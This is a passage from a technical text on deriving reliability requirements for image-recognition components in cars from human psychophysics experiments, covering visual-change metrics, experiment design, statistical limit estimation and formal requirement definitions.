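Δv can rank images with the same transformation from lightly to heavily changed. It doesn't measure whether frost at 0.8 is as hard to see through as blur at 0.8, so an engineer should not apply a limit for one to the other without evidence that people respond to both in the same way.

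### Alternatives to VIF

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small areas of two images by their brightness, contrast and structure. It can detect damage that pixel error understates. *Rethinking Communication Metrics*, a 2026 paper on measuring meaning in transmitted images, gives blurred object boundaries and smeared edges as examples. In Sheikh and Bovik's study, SSIM had a correlation of 0.91 with people's ratings, higher than the pixel-based score but lower than VIF.

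An engineer could use SSIM to check results from VIF, but the two measures are not fully independent. Seshadrinathan and Bovik (2008) found through mathematical analysis that the structural part of SSIM is closely related to the score from which VIF was developed. If SSIM and VIF rank images in the same order, this may be partly because they measure similar things.

Some newer scores, such as learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), use neural networks. LPIPS runs both images through a network trained to recognise objects and measures how much the network's internal responses differ. It may suit a wider range of changes than VIF, including changes to texture. Shen and colleagues still chose VIF because the range of changes it can handle follows from its definition, while the range for a learned score may depend unpredictably on its training images. *A new Image Similarity Metric*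 (2026) similarly criticises the networks behind such scores as black boxes.

Using LPIPS to set a requirement also risks circularity. If its network is too sensitive to faint noise in the same way as the component under test, it will give faintly noisy images a high score. Some of these images could then fall outside the range that the component must tolerate, and the test would miss this oversensitivity. Measuring people's limits on the same scale would reduce the risk, but the scale would still partly reflect how a network processes images.

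The visibility model in *HDR-VDP-2*, by Mantiuk, Kim and colleagues, predicts the probability that an average observer will notice a difference between two images. It takes the physical light in the scene as its input and covers conditions from night to daylight. It accounts for glare caused by light scattering inside the eye, which matters when a driver faces headlights. It does not cover colour differences or motion.

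One of the paper's examples is the view through a windshield with and without a pedestrian. An engineer could add the same frost to both versions and calculate whether the pedestrian would still be noticeable. This calculation assesses the pedestrian's visibility, whereas Δv compares the whole frosted image with the clear one. However, noticing that something is there is easier than recognising it as a pedestrian. The model also needs calibrated measurements of light, which an ordinary photograph doesn't contain.

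Some of the evidence for testing such models comes from much simpler tasks than driving. For HDR-VDP's *Distortions in complex images*, people had to pick one of four images shown side by side, to measure how strong a distortion had to be before they detected it. The distortions included noise, blur and compression, each in a small part of a photograph. Average brightness was about 12 to 36 candelas per square metre, far brighter than an unlit road at night.

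*Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Hammou et al., 2025) tested 34 image quality scores against three known properties of early vision: how faint a pattern people can detect, how well a texture hides a distortion, and when two patterns appear to have equal contrast. LPIPS and a multi-resolution version of SSIM could predict the hiding effect. Ordinary SSIM gave too much weight to fine detail.

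The scores generally failed to reproduce contrast constancy, which is people's tendency to see clearly visible patterns as having about the same contrast whether the detail is fine or coarse. This failure is relevant because most requirements based on human vision concern clearly visible changes. But even a score that passed all three tests could be wrong about whether people recognise a car, because none of the tests involved recognising anything. Whichever scale an engineer chooses, the limit on it has to come from people who try to identify the objects.

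## Measuring what people can still recognise

To find out what people tolerate, researchers show them altered photographs for a fraction of a second and ask what is in each one. For each transformation, they plot the share of correct answers against the amount of visual change to get a performance curve. Hu and colleagues ran such an experiment for their 2022 paper, and Shen and colleagues ran a larger one in 2024. Both groups based their design on *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), a laboratory study comparing people with three neural networks.

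### The procedure

1. Choose the question and the answers on offer. In a forced-choice task, participants must pick one of the offered answers for every image, and guess if they are unsure. Geirhos and colleagues offered 16 everyday categories, such as car, dog and chair. The networks chose among 1,000 labels, including over a hundred breeds of dog, but most people would just call the animal a dog.
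2. Collect photographs for which the correct answer is known. They should resemble the images on which the component will be tested.
3. Alter each photograph by a randomly chosen amount, and check that the results cover the whole scale of visual change.
4. Show a small mark in the centre of the screen so that people look there, then show the photograph. In the 2018 study, the mark lasted 300 milliseconds (ms) and the photograph 200 ms, or a fifth of a second.
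5. Replace the photograph immediately with a mask, which is a pattern of random noise that interrupts any further processing of the image in the brain.
6. Record the answer. Participants in the 2018 study had 1.5 seconds to click on a category. They missed this deadline in about 2% of trials, which counted as wrong answers.
7. Collect answers from several people for each photograph, but never show anyone two versions of the same one. Someone who has already seen the clear version might recognise the frosted one from memory.
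8. Collect answers for the unaltered photographs under the same conditions. People make some mistakes in 200 ms even on clear images, and the comparison should not blame the frost for these.
9. Discard the answers of participants who misunderstood the task or clicked at random. A short qualification test and some very easy images can identify them.

### Fixed levels and staircases

Psychologists have two standard ways to choose how strongly to alter each image. One is to use fixed levels, which they choose in advance and test equally often. To test contrast, Geirhos and colleagues used eight levels from 1% to 100%, with 10 photographs from each category at each level. Each participant completed 1,280 trials, which took 47 minutes without breaks. Testing fixed levels shows the whole performance curve, but it uses many trials on images that everybody or nobody recognises.

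An adaptive staircase sets the strength of each change based on the person's previous answers. In a common version, the change becomes stronger after two correct answers in a row and weaker after every mistake. The staircase settles at the level where the change is equally likely to become stronger or weaker. If p is the chance of a correct answer, this happens when p² = ½, so p is about 0.71. A few dozen trials are often enough to find this level for one person.

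A staircase saves effort when an engineer needs only one point on the curve, such as when comparing how well different drivers see through frost. It can also show roughly which range a larger experiment should cover. But the limit in a requirement is the point where accuracy starts to fall, which happens at a much lower frost level than the one where accuracy reaches 71%. A staircase that settled at 95% would need 14 correct answers in a row before each increase in frost, so the level would rarely rise. Photographs also differ in difficulty, and a staircase would reduce the frost after a mistake even if the mistake happened because the car was unusual.

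Hu et al. and Shen et al. both used a variant of fixed levels in which they chose parameter values at random and then grouped the images by visual change.

### The 2022 and 2024 experiments

| | 2022 experiment | 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Car or not car | Which of 16 categories |
| Transformations | 8 | 14 |
| Participants | About 2,000 | 7,718 |
| Answers on altered images | 40,000 | About 70,000 |
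| Answers on original images | 40,000 | About 50,000 |
| Viewing time | 200 ms, then a mask | 200 ms, then a mask |

For the 2022 experiment, Hu and colleagues used 13,000 photographs of cars and 13,000 of other things from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. According to the project's web page, *Obtaining Human Experiment Data*, these came from ImageNet's training images. The researchers made 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each transformation. Participants worked in batches of 20 images on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and five people responded to each image. Hu and colleagues also ran four of the transformations on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small, blurry-looking pictures.

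If the 1,000 altered images were spread evenly over the scale, each tenth of it would contain 100 images and 500 answers. At an accuracy of 95%, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points. In practice the margin is larger, because five answers about the same photograph are not independent. An experiment of this size can detect a clear drop in recognition, but it can easily miss a drop of one point.

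The 2024 experiment covered four kinds of noise, six kinds of blur, two colour changes, brightness and frost. It collected about 5,000 answers on altered images for each transformation, the same number as in 2022, so the additional participants allowed Shen and colleagues to include more transformations but did not make each curve much more precise. The answers on original images could be used for several transformations.

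Shen and colleagues recruited a crowd because they wanted to measure the average person. Their participants gave about 16 answers each. In the 2018 laboratory study, most experiments had only five or six participants, each answering more than a thousand times. That many answers give a reliable curve for each person, but with so few people, one participant with unusually good eyesight can noticeably raise the average.

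Engineers can reuse these data only for similar images and the same task. Hu and colleagues suggest that results from road scenes would apply to other road scenes from the same area, taken with cameras of the same resolution and quality. A limit measured on ImageNet photographs, which often show one large object, may not hold for a small car at the edge of a street scene.

### Two answers or sixteen

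With two options, people get 50% right by guessing. With sixteen, they get 6.25%. If k is the share of images that people really recognise and g is the chance of guessing correctly, then the share of correct answers is

p = g + (1 − g)k.

This assumes that people either recognise the object or guess blindly, which is a simplification.

| Images really recognised | Correct with 2 options | Correct with 16 options |
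|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 95% | 91% |
| 50% | 75% | 53% |
| 0% | 50% | 6% |

When there are two options, people who can't recognise an image still guess correctly about half the time, so measured accuracy falls by only half as much as recognition does. To measure recognition with the same precision near the 90% level, an experiment with two options needs about twice as many answers as one with sixteen. With fewer, researchers may miss the start of the decline and set the limit too high. The component would then have to handle images that people had already begun to have trouble recognising.

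Accuracy on a choice between "car" and "not car" can also hide how many cars people miss. Suppose people look at 100 photographs of cars and 100 of other things through heavy frost, and answer "not car" whenever they are unsure. If they recognise 60 of the cars, they get 160 of the 200 answers right, which is 80% accuracy, but they miss 40% of the cars. An engineer who cares about collisions should therefore plot missed cars separately from false alarms.

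Sixteen options reduce the effect of guessing, but they may not match the component's task. If a component only has to find cars, it doesn't matter whether people can tell a clock from an oven. One compromise would be to offer several kinds of road object, such as car, truck, bicycle and pedestrian, and a "none of these" option.

### Why 200 milliseconds

When someone looks at a photograph, signals pass from the eye through a series of visual areas in the brain. Later areas also send signals back to earlier ones, which takes more time. The networks in the 2018 study processed each image in a single forward pass, without such feedback. Geirhos and colleagues therefore kept the viewing time short and added a mask, so that people would have to rely mainly on their own first forward pass. People still had enough time for ordinary photographs, which they can reliably identify in less than 200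 ms.

Hu and colleagues also defend the time limit as fair, citing the psychologist Chaz Firestone. Firestone argues in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020) that a lower score does not by itself show a lack of ability, because the test may restrict one side more than the other. Researchers can correct for this by giving people the machine's restrictions, giving the machine people's restrictions, or adapting the task to each. Funke, Borowski and colleagues add in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021) that researchers can misinterpret results because they judge machines from a human point of view.

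These arguments matter most when researchers want to know whether people and networks have the same abilities, which is not the purpose of a safety requirement. Although the time limit is fair to the component, it can make the requirement too easy, because a driver can look at the car ahead for a second or longer, look again, and see it move. If frost makes a car unrecognisable when seen for 200 ms but not for a full second, the driver would still notice it, while a component that meets a requirement based on the 200 ms limit might not.

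Drivers can also be at a disadvantage, because they divide their attention between the road, the mirrors and the dashboard, whereas participants wait for one photograph in a known place. So 200 ms of full attention may be a reasonable model of a quick glance, but not of watching the road steadily.

### How much a longer look helps

In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) directly measured how viewing time affects recognition. They used 5,000 unaltered photographs of household objects, half from ImageNet and half from ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that people took in their own homes. They cropped each photograph around the object and showed it for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 ms, or for 10 seconds. A mask then appeared for half a second, after which participants chose from 50 categories with no time limit.

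Seven people saw each photograph at each of the six viewing times. After removing faulty images and trials, Mayo and colleagues had 200,382 answers from 2,647 Mechanical Turk workers on 4,771 photographs. They defined an image's minimum viewing time as the shortest time at which most participants recognised it.

People recognised most images easily, but they needed to see some for more than 250 ms. These tended to show unusual examples of an object, partly hidden objects or difficult lighting, and some were blurry. In a laboratory check, people recognised nearly all the images when they had 10 seconds, including the hardest ones. A longer look helps with some of the conditions a requirement is meant to cover.

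Mayo and colleagues did not add frost or blur in controlled amounts, so their results cannot be used to convert a limit measured at 200 ms into one for a longer look. An engineer could measure the difference by running the same experiment at two viewing times, such as 200 ms and 2 seconds. If people tolerate about as much frost at both, the choice of viewing time hardly matters. If they tolerate much more in 2 seconds, the requirement should state which viewing time it assumes and why that time suits the driving task.

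### Unknown screens

Geirhos and colleagues avoided Mechanical Turk because researchers cannot properly control the viewing time, screen settings, viewing angle or attention of online participants. Their own participants sat in a dark room with their heads on a chin rest, 123 cm from the monitor.

In the laboratory check by Mayo and colleagues, twelve people viewed 200 of the photographs used online, on a fast monitor with an experimenter present. With 10 seconds to look, they were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the online workers, probably because they were less distracted. At 17 ms they were about half as accurate as the online workers, probably because many home screens show such a brief image for nearly twice as long as intended.

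Timing errors matter less at 200 ms. A typical screen redraws every 17 ms, so one extra redraw doubles a 17 ms exposure but lengthens a 200 ms exposure by only about 8%. Distraction affects original and altered images alike, so comparing the two removes part of its effect. It still adds random mistakes, which make a small drop in accuracy harder to detect.

Brightness is harder to correct for. Someone with a dim laptop beside a sunny window sees less contrast than the image file contains, and may stop recognising the car at a lighter level of frost than someone in a dark room. Online results average over people with different screens and lighting. For transformations that change brightness or contrast, an engineer should repeat at least part of the experiment on a calibrated screen.

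The apparent size of the image also varies. Photographs in the 2018 study spanned 3 degrees of the participant's view, about the width of a car seen from behind at 34 metres. Someone who sits half as far from the screen sees everything twice as large. Mayo and colleagues estimated the apparent size for each online worker. They measured the screen by having the worker match a credit card to a shape on it, and used the eye's blind spot to work out how far away the worker was sitting.

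### Whose eyesight to measure

The participants in the 2018 study were students aged 19 to 28 with normal or corrected vision, and one of the researchers took part in most of the experiments. Mechanical Turk workers are more varied, but the 2022 and 2024 experiments screened them for misunderstandings and random clicking, so someone with poor eyesight could pass.

The ability to see contrast declines with age, so an average over young adults may overstate how much frost older drivers can see through. Including people who should be wearing glasses may pull the average below what a driver with legally adequate eyesight can see through. The engineer therefore has to decide which drivers the requirement should represent. Recording each participant's age, eyesight and driving experience would at least show how much the limit depends on that decision.

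Experience can also help people in ways that have little to do with eyesight. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (2022) points out that drivers cannot separate what they see of a pedestrian from what they know about how pedestrians look and behave. It also notes that people, unlike algorithms, get tired. Short batches of 20 images help with tiredness but give participants little time to get used to the task. In the 2018 study, participants practised for about 10 minutes before each experiment.

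### Reusing results for similar transformations

Shen and colleagues estimate that the full experiment for one transformation, with 2,000 images and five participants per image, takes about 5.55 hours of answering time, or 2 seconds per answer. Mayo and colleagues paid just over $10 an hour. At that rate, wages would be about $60, before website fees and rejected work. Having to run a separate experiment for every new task, kind of image and transformation is a bigger burden than these wages.

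Some transformations may not need their own experiment. In the 2024 data, the performance curves for shot, impulse, Gaussian and uniform noise were statistically indistinguishable from one another. The same was true of five kinds of blur (median, Gaussian, glass, defocus and a simple averaging blur). Motion blur differed from these five, perhaps because it smears an image in only one direction. If one experiment had been enough for each group, Shen and colleagues could have measured 7 transformations instead of 14.

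They treated two curves as similar if their 83% confidence intervals overlapped. When two intervals are about equally wide, a gap between them corresponds roughly to a significant difference at the usual 5% level. But overlap does not prove that two curves are the same, because a small experiment produces wide intervals that overlap easily. It would be safer to agree in advance on the largest acceptable difference and then check that the data rule out anything larger.

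If two kinds of noise affect people equally, the human results can be shared between them. Neural networks can still respond differently to each kind, so an engineer has to test the component on both.

Shen and colleagues also propose a quick way to find similar transformations before measuring either curve. Participants look at altered images and say whether the same transformation produced them. If their answers are no better than chance, the transformations count as similar. Each pair takes less than a minute, which cuts the experiment from about 5.55 hours to 5 minutes.

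Shen and colleagues admit that two transformations can look completely different and still make objects equally hard to recognise. The quick test would not detect this, so the engineer would run an unnecessary experiment. The results also depend on who takes part, so the researchers recommend people with normal eyesight and some knowledge of image alterations.

A mistake in the other direction would be more serious, because the engineer would use the wrong limit. With 20 answers, a participant needs at least 15 correct to do significantly better than chance. Someone who can tell two transformations apart well enough to be right 65% of the time would get fewer than 15 correct about three times in four. A quick test therefore needs enough answers to detect such a person, even if it takes longer than a minute.

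### Newer data on human recognition

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) screened 19 students for normal vision and colour blindness, then collected 11,400 answers from them in a dark laboratory. Participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 categories. The images covered six kinds of distortion at five strengths, which gives about 380 answers for each combination.

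The distortions are deliberately unnatural. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. Li and colleagues wanted distortions that networks would not have been trained on, and images from the web already include plenty of blur and noise. The data therefore can't be used to set a limit for frost or rain, but they show that a laboratory can collect people's answers with a viewing time much closer to a driver's.

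Response times can add information to accuracy scores. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026), 165 online participants identified 93.0% of the original images and about 87% of the partly covered ones, and they took about 30 ms longer on the covered ones. A transformation might slow people down before it causes mistakes, and a limit based only on accuracy would miss that delay.

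*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) asked 50 people to identify objects from fragments of their outlines, choosing from 12 answers, and compared them with about 1,000 models. Like the mosaic and sticker images, these fragments test how people combine partial information, but they do not correspond to a particular kind of weather.

### Replacing participants with models

A model that predicted people's answers would make most of these experiments unnecessary. In *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with a small version of the YOLOv4 detector. They compared its confidence that a person in camouflage was present with how quickly people found the person and how much the person stood out. The detector's confidence agreed with the human results overall, but not at close distances,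 where high-contrast patches on the clothing affected the detector differently from people. Engineers designing cars most need reliable predictions for pedestrians at close range.

Mayo and colleagues tried to predict how long people need to look at an image to recognise it. They used three measures from a neural network: how early in training it learned the image, how many of its layers it needed to reach an answer, and how small a change to the image could make it give a wrong answer. Together, these measures sorted images into short, medium and long viewing times with 47.7% accuracy, which is better than chance but too low to replace participants.

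A model that is as accurate as people may still fail on different images. Li and colleagues measured this with a score that is 1 if a person and a model make mistakes on exactly the same images and 0 if their mistakes coincide only as often as chance would predict. Scores ranged from 0 to 0.4. These scores don't rule out using a model to estimate a limit, because two observers could make different mistakes and still have similar performance curves. But an engineer would have to measure people as well to find out whether the curves agree.

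General-purpose models that answer questions about images are not an obvious solution either, since *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) found many weaknesses in such models on vision tests designed for people. Any stand-in model also carries the same risk of circularity as LPIPS. For now, a model is more useful for planning the experiment, for example to find the range of frost where answers start to change, so that participants can spend more of their time on that range.

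## Turning human answers into a limit

The experiment gives an engineer thousands of answers, each for a photograph with a known amount of visual change, Δv. The engineer uses them to set the requirement as a single number, the largest Δv at which people still do as well as on the original photographs. To find this limit, Hu and colleagues look for the point where people's performance drops by a statistically significant amount.

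Each transformation has two estimated limits. The limit t_c concerns correctness, which is how often people are right about what the photograph shows. The limit t_p concerns agreement, which is how often the answers for an altered photograph match the answers for its original, whether or not those answers were right.

### The 2022 procedure

1. Calculate Δv for every pair of original and altered photographs, and sort the pairs by it.
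2. Divide the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width, and calculate the share of correct answers in each.
3. Fit a smoothing spline, a flexible curve that follows the trend of the points without passing through every one. This reduces the effect of random variation and outliers.
4. Compare the accuracy in each interval with the accuracy on the originals, using a one-sided binomial test. The test gives the probability, p, of getting so few correct answers if the change had made no difference.
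5. Take as t_c the Δv at which the drop first becomes significant, meaning that p falls below 0.05.

Suppose people are right about 95% of the originals, and 45 of the 50 answers in an interval are correct. Chance alone would produce 45 or fewer correct answers about 10% of the time, so the drop in accuracy is not significant. With 44 correct answers, the probability is 3.8%, and the drop counts as significant.

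The procedure for t_p is the same except for the baseline. Nobody saw both versions of a photograph, so agreement is between different people. Two people who are each right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, give the same answer to a two-option question only 90.5% of the time, even if the images are identical. Hu and colleagues therefore use the agreement for the 5% of pairs with the smallest Δv as the baseline. With 1,000 pairs per transformation, this baseline comes from 50 pairs, so it is uncertain by several percentage points.

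### An unclear rule

Hu and colleagues word step 5 differently. They describe p as the probability that accuracy in an interval is below accuracy on the originals, and choose the smallest Δv for which p is at least 0.05. Taken literally, this rule would select the first interval and set the limit close to zero, because people recognise cars through the faintest frost as well as through clear glass, so p there is far above 0.05.

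The meaning of p depends on the direction of the test. In an example from Crump Lab's *Binomial Test*, a pigeon is correct 65 times out of 100. In a test of whether the pigeon does better than chance, p is about 0.002, but in a test of whether it does worse, p is above 0.999. Reversing the direction does not fix the rule, though, because p is large in either direction when people do equally well on both kinds of image.

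The published accuracy limits for ordinary photographs start at 0.48, so Hu and colleagues must have applied a different rule from the one they printed. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the limit as the point where performance drops significantly. *Reliability Requirements*, a web page about the same method for object detection, also describes checking whether performance is lower than on the original images "with sufficient statistical significance". They therefore most likely used the version in step 5. An engineer reproducing the limits should confirm this in the estimation code, which the paper's online supplement, *Overview of our requirement instantiation and checking methods*, refers to.

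The paper sets the limit at the upper edge of the chosen interval. If that interval is the first with a significant drop in human performance, the tolerated range includes some images on which people already do worse. Ending the range with the previous interval would avoid this.

Object detection needs two tests because a detector can fail in two ways. Precision is the share of reported objects that are really there, and recall is the share of real objects that are reported. *Reliability Requirements* estimates a range for each and keeps the smaller one. It does this only for the combination of precision and recall with the most human data, then uses the result for all other combinations.

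### The published limits

These are the limits for recognising cars in ImageNet's ordinary photographs and CIFAR-10's tiny ones.

| Transformation | t_c, ImageNet | t_p, ImageNet | t_c, CIFAR-10 | t_p, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | not measured | not measured |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | not measured | not measured |
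| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 | not measured | not measured |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | not measured | not measured |

The paper's text gives brightness limits of 0.8 and 0.86, but its table gives 0.87 for both. The human data are public, so an engineer can recalculate the limits before putting either pair into a requirement.

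Small differences in Δv matter near the end of the scale. The two limits for defocus blur are 0.94, where 6% of the visual information remains, and 0.98, where 2% remains, so going from the first to the second removes two thirds of what was left.

Colour jitter has by far the lowest accuracy limit on ImageNet. This may be because Δv ignores colour, so a photograph with wildly wrong colours can be hard to recognise but still have a low score. Or colour jitter may rarely produce a Δv much above 0.48, in which case the limit would partly reflect where the data end. The performance curve would show whether people's accuracy falls there.

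The contrast limits of 0.77 and 0.28 would mean that, between these two values, people are right as often as before but make their mistakes on different photographs. This is possible because, with 5% of answers wrong on the originals and 5% wrong on the altered images, agreement can be anywhere from 90% to 100%, depending on how many of the mistakes coincide. But the low t_p may also come from the small baseline. Moderate increases in contrast have a Δv of 0, so the baseline pairs for contrast may include many images that are clearer than their originals. On CIFAR-10 the order of the two limits is reversed, which is another reason not to rely on 0.28.

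For frost, t_p is higher than t_c. A simpler explanation than people keeping their answers under frost that made them wrong is that agreement is a less sensitive measure than accuracy. With 50 answers and unrelated mistakes, a drop in accuracy from 95% becomes significant at 88%. A drop in agreement from 90.5% becomes significant only at 82%, which agreement doesn't reach until accuracy is down to about 86%, and this alone would make t_p higher than t_c.

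### More answers, lower limits

A drop in accuracy can be real even if it is not statistically significant, and the test can detect smaller drops when it has more answers. The example below again assumes 95% accuracy on the originals.

| Answers in the interval | Wrong answers needed for a significant drop | Accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 88.0% |
| 100 | 10 | 90.0% |
| 250 | 19 | 92.4% |
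| 500 | 34 | 93.2% |

If true accuracy in an interval has fallen to 90%, a test with 50 answers misses the drop about 62% of the time, and a test with 250 answers misses it about 10% of the time. A researcher who collects fewer answers will therefore tend to report that people tolerate more frost. After correcting for guesses, a fall in accuracy from 95% to 88% means that the share of images people recognise, rather than guess, has fallen from 90% to 76%.

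The 2022 intervals were probably at the small end of this table. The paper does not give the number of intervals, but its limits include both 0.60 and 0.61, so if every limit is the edge of an interval, the intervals must be narrower than 0.02. Each would then contain, on average, fewer than 20 photographs, or 100 answers.

Testing many small intervals can also have the opposite effect and make the tolerated range too short, if the limit is set at the first interval that shows a significant drop. Even if accuracy stayed at 95% over 20 intervals of 50 answers, at least one would show such a drop by chance more than half the time. The spline in step 3 helps because it smooths out isolated dips. But if the test treats the smoothed value as though it came from 50 answers, it still detects no drop until the curve has fallen to 88%.

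The binomial test also assumes that answers are independent, but five answers about the same photograph are likely to be correlated. If a car is at such an odd angle that all five people miss it, that photograph alone supplies five of the six mistakes needed for a significant drop in an interval of 50 answers. A standard correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (5 − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between answers to the same photograph. If ρ were 0.3, 50 answers would count as only about 23 independent ones. Without the correction, the test finds significant drops too often.

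### Setting a margin in advance

Medical researchers who want to show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one cannot prove that the difference is exactly zero, so they agree in advance on the largest loss they would accept, called the non-inferiority margin, and check whether the data rule out a larger one. An engineer can set a limit on frost in the same way, by fitting one curve to all the human answers and finding the frost level at which the curve has fallen by the margin.

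Suppose people are right about 95% of the original images, and the altered images fall into ten intervals of Δv with 500 answers each. In these invented data, accuracy stays at 95% up to a Δv of 0.6 and then falls.

| Middle of the interval | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | 94.7% |
| 0.75 | 92.9% |
| 0.85 | 82.9% |
| 0.95 | 62.1% |

A suitable curve for a two-option task starts at 95% and falls towards 50%, the level of pure guessing:

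m(v) = 0.5 + 0.45 / (1 + e^((v − c)/w)).

Here m(v) is the accuracy at visual change v, c is the point where the curve is halfway down, and w sets how gradually it falls. For these data, the best fit is c = 0.90 and w = 0.05. If δ is the margin, the curve has fallen by exactly δ at

t = c + w · ln(δ / (0.45 − δ)).

With a margin of 2 percentage points, t = 0.90 − 0.05 × 3.07, or about 0.75. A margin of 1 point would give 0.71, and one of 5 points would give 0.80. The engineer therefore has to choose the margin before seeing the data, or they could pick whichever one gives a convenient limit. A 2-point loss of accuracy in a two-option task corresponds to 4 more unrecognised objects in every 100, and the people responsible for safety should decide whether that is acceptable.

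With 500 answers per interval, the estimate of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.018. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives a lower bound of 0.72, so the engineer can be 95% confident that the true limit is at least this high. The next table repeats the calculation with the same percentages but fewer answers. Its second column shows where the fitted curve reaches the accuracy that the 2022 test would need to detect a drop.

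| Answers per interval | Drop becomes significant | Limit with a 2-point margin | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| 250 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

Collecting fewer answers widens the range under the significance rule but narrows it under the lower bound.

Which bound to use depends on the purpose of the requirement. The lower bound includes only images that people have been shown to handle, so a developer cannot object that the component has to see through frost that people can't. But the lower bound also gives a narrower range, which is easier for the component to pass. If a developer runs only a small experiment, the lower bound will leave out frost that drivers can see through. A regulator could prevent this by using the upper bound, or by requiring enough data to bring the two bounds within, say,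 0.1 of each other.

With real data, an engineer can find the bounds by resampling. The engineer draws photographs at random from the experiment, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as before, then fits the curve again and records the limit. After a thousand rounds, the lower bound is the value that the lowest 5% of the limits fall below. All five answers to a photograph must stay with it in each draw, so that the bounds account for the correlation between those answers.

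### Using a limit for other photographs

Hu and colleagues wanted their limits to apply to photographs the participants had not seen. To check this, they drew two random subsets, each with 60% of the experiment's images, and compared the splines for these subsets with the spline for all the results. The 83% confidence intervals overlapped for all eight transformations, so they concluded that the limits would not change.

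This check is weaker than it sounds. Every image in a subset is also in the full set, and two random 60% subsets share on average 60% of their images, so the splines were bound to look alike. Similar splines also don't guarantee similar limits. If an interval has 50 answers in the full set, it has about 30 in a subset, and with 30 answers a drop from 95% is significant only when it reaches 83%. The same curve would then give a higher limit. A stricter check would be to divide the photographs in half, estimate the limit from each half and compare the results.

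The limits change with the kind of photograph. All four accuracy limits are lower on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, with the limit for frost dropping from 0.84 to 0.61 and the limit for JPEG compression from 0.94 to 0.60. CIFAR-10 images are tiny and contain little detail, so people probably have less left to use when frost or compression removes some of it.

A distant car in a road scene may cover no more pixels than a CIFAR-10 picture, so the engineer could measure limits separately for several object sizes, starting with the apparent size of a car at the distance where the vehicle must begin to brake.

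### The average, the best or the weakest viewer

All the published limits describe a crowd, in which nobody answered enough questions for a performance curve of their own.

A few people who do badly can pull a pooled limit below the limit for a typical person. Suppose that at some level of frost nine drivers out of ten are still right 95% of the time, but the tenth is down to 65%. The average has fallen 3 points to 92%, which already exceeds a 2-point margin. The group's limit would therefore be set at a lower level of frost than the level at which most of its members have any difficulty.

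Using the weakest viewer would make the requirement even easier to meet, and a component that only just met it could be worse than nearly every driver it replaced. A good argument for using the best viewers instead is that if some people can reliably recognise the car, the photograph must contain enough information to do so, and a component's failure can't be blamed on the photograph. But these people may have unusually sharp eyes, and the resulting requirement would exceed what most licensed drivers can do.

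A practical compromise is to use a percentile, such as the limit that a quarter of licensed drivers reach or exceed. This is also safer than using the best participant's limit, which will partly reflect luck if each person's limit is uncertain.

Any such choice requires a limit for each person, and psychologists have quick methods for estimating one. *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* (Chopin, Szinte and colleagues, 2026) compares several in simulated experiments of 60 to 120 trials. That many trials is too few to find exactly where one driver's accuracy begins to fall, but it may be enough to find the middle of the driver's curve, where accuracy changes fastest. If different drivers' curves have about the same shape, the engineer can take the shape from a large pooled experiment and use each driver's midpoint to place it on the scale. The engineer can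 check whether the shapes are similar enough by collecting over a thousand answers from each of a few drivers.

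## Writing the requirement formally

A car maker and the supplier of its perception component need to agree on whether the component is good enough. *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* (Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh, 2021) reports that the two sides had no clear formal way to exchange perception requirements at the time. A sentence such as "accuracy should not decrease in frost up to 0.84" leaves room for dispute because it doesn't specify which photographs to use, how much frost to put on each, or what to compare the accuracy with. The 2022 paper by Hu and colleagues resolves most of this ambiguity with two definitions.

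### Correctness preservation

Let f be the component and f* the correct answers. The score m(f, f*, D) measures how well the two match on images drawn from a distribution D, meaning a rule for how often each kind of image turns up. For a classifier, m is usually accuracy. The original images come from a distribution P. To produce the altered ones, draw an original from P, draw a strength for the transformation, apply it, and keep the result only if its visual change is at most t_c. The requirement is

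m(f, f*, altered images with Δv ≤ t_c) ≥ m(f, f*, originals).

In words, the component must do at least as well on images within the tolerated range as on the originals. For frost and the task of recognising cars, this becomes

accuracy(frosted images with Δv ≤ 0.84) ≥ accuracy(clear images).

Both sides are averages over many images, so one misread photograph does not violate the requirement. In the 2020 position paper, by contrast, a single changed output was enough to fail a component.

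### Prediction preservation

The second definition compares the component's outputs with each other. Let d(f(x), f(x′)) be 0 if the component gives an original x and its altered version x′ the same label, and 1 if it gives them different labels. The agreement score for a set of pairs is

s = 1 − (average of d over the pairs),

which is simply the share of pairs with matching labels. The requirement is

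s(pairs with Δv ≤ t_p) ≥ s(pairs with Δv ≤ ε).

The right-hand side is the agreement after minimal changes. Comparing each original with itself would always give a score of 1, and a component could then fail by changing a single label. Hu and colleagues instead rank the pairs by visual change and use the least changed ones as the baseline, so ε is whatever value of Δv cuts off that bottom share. For frost, the requirement is

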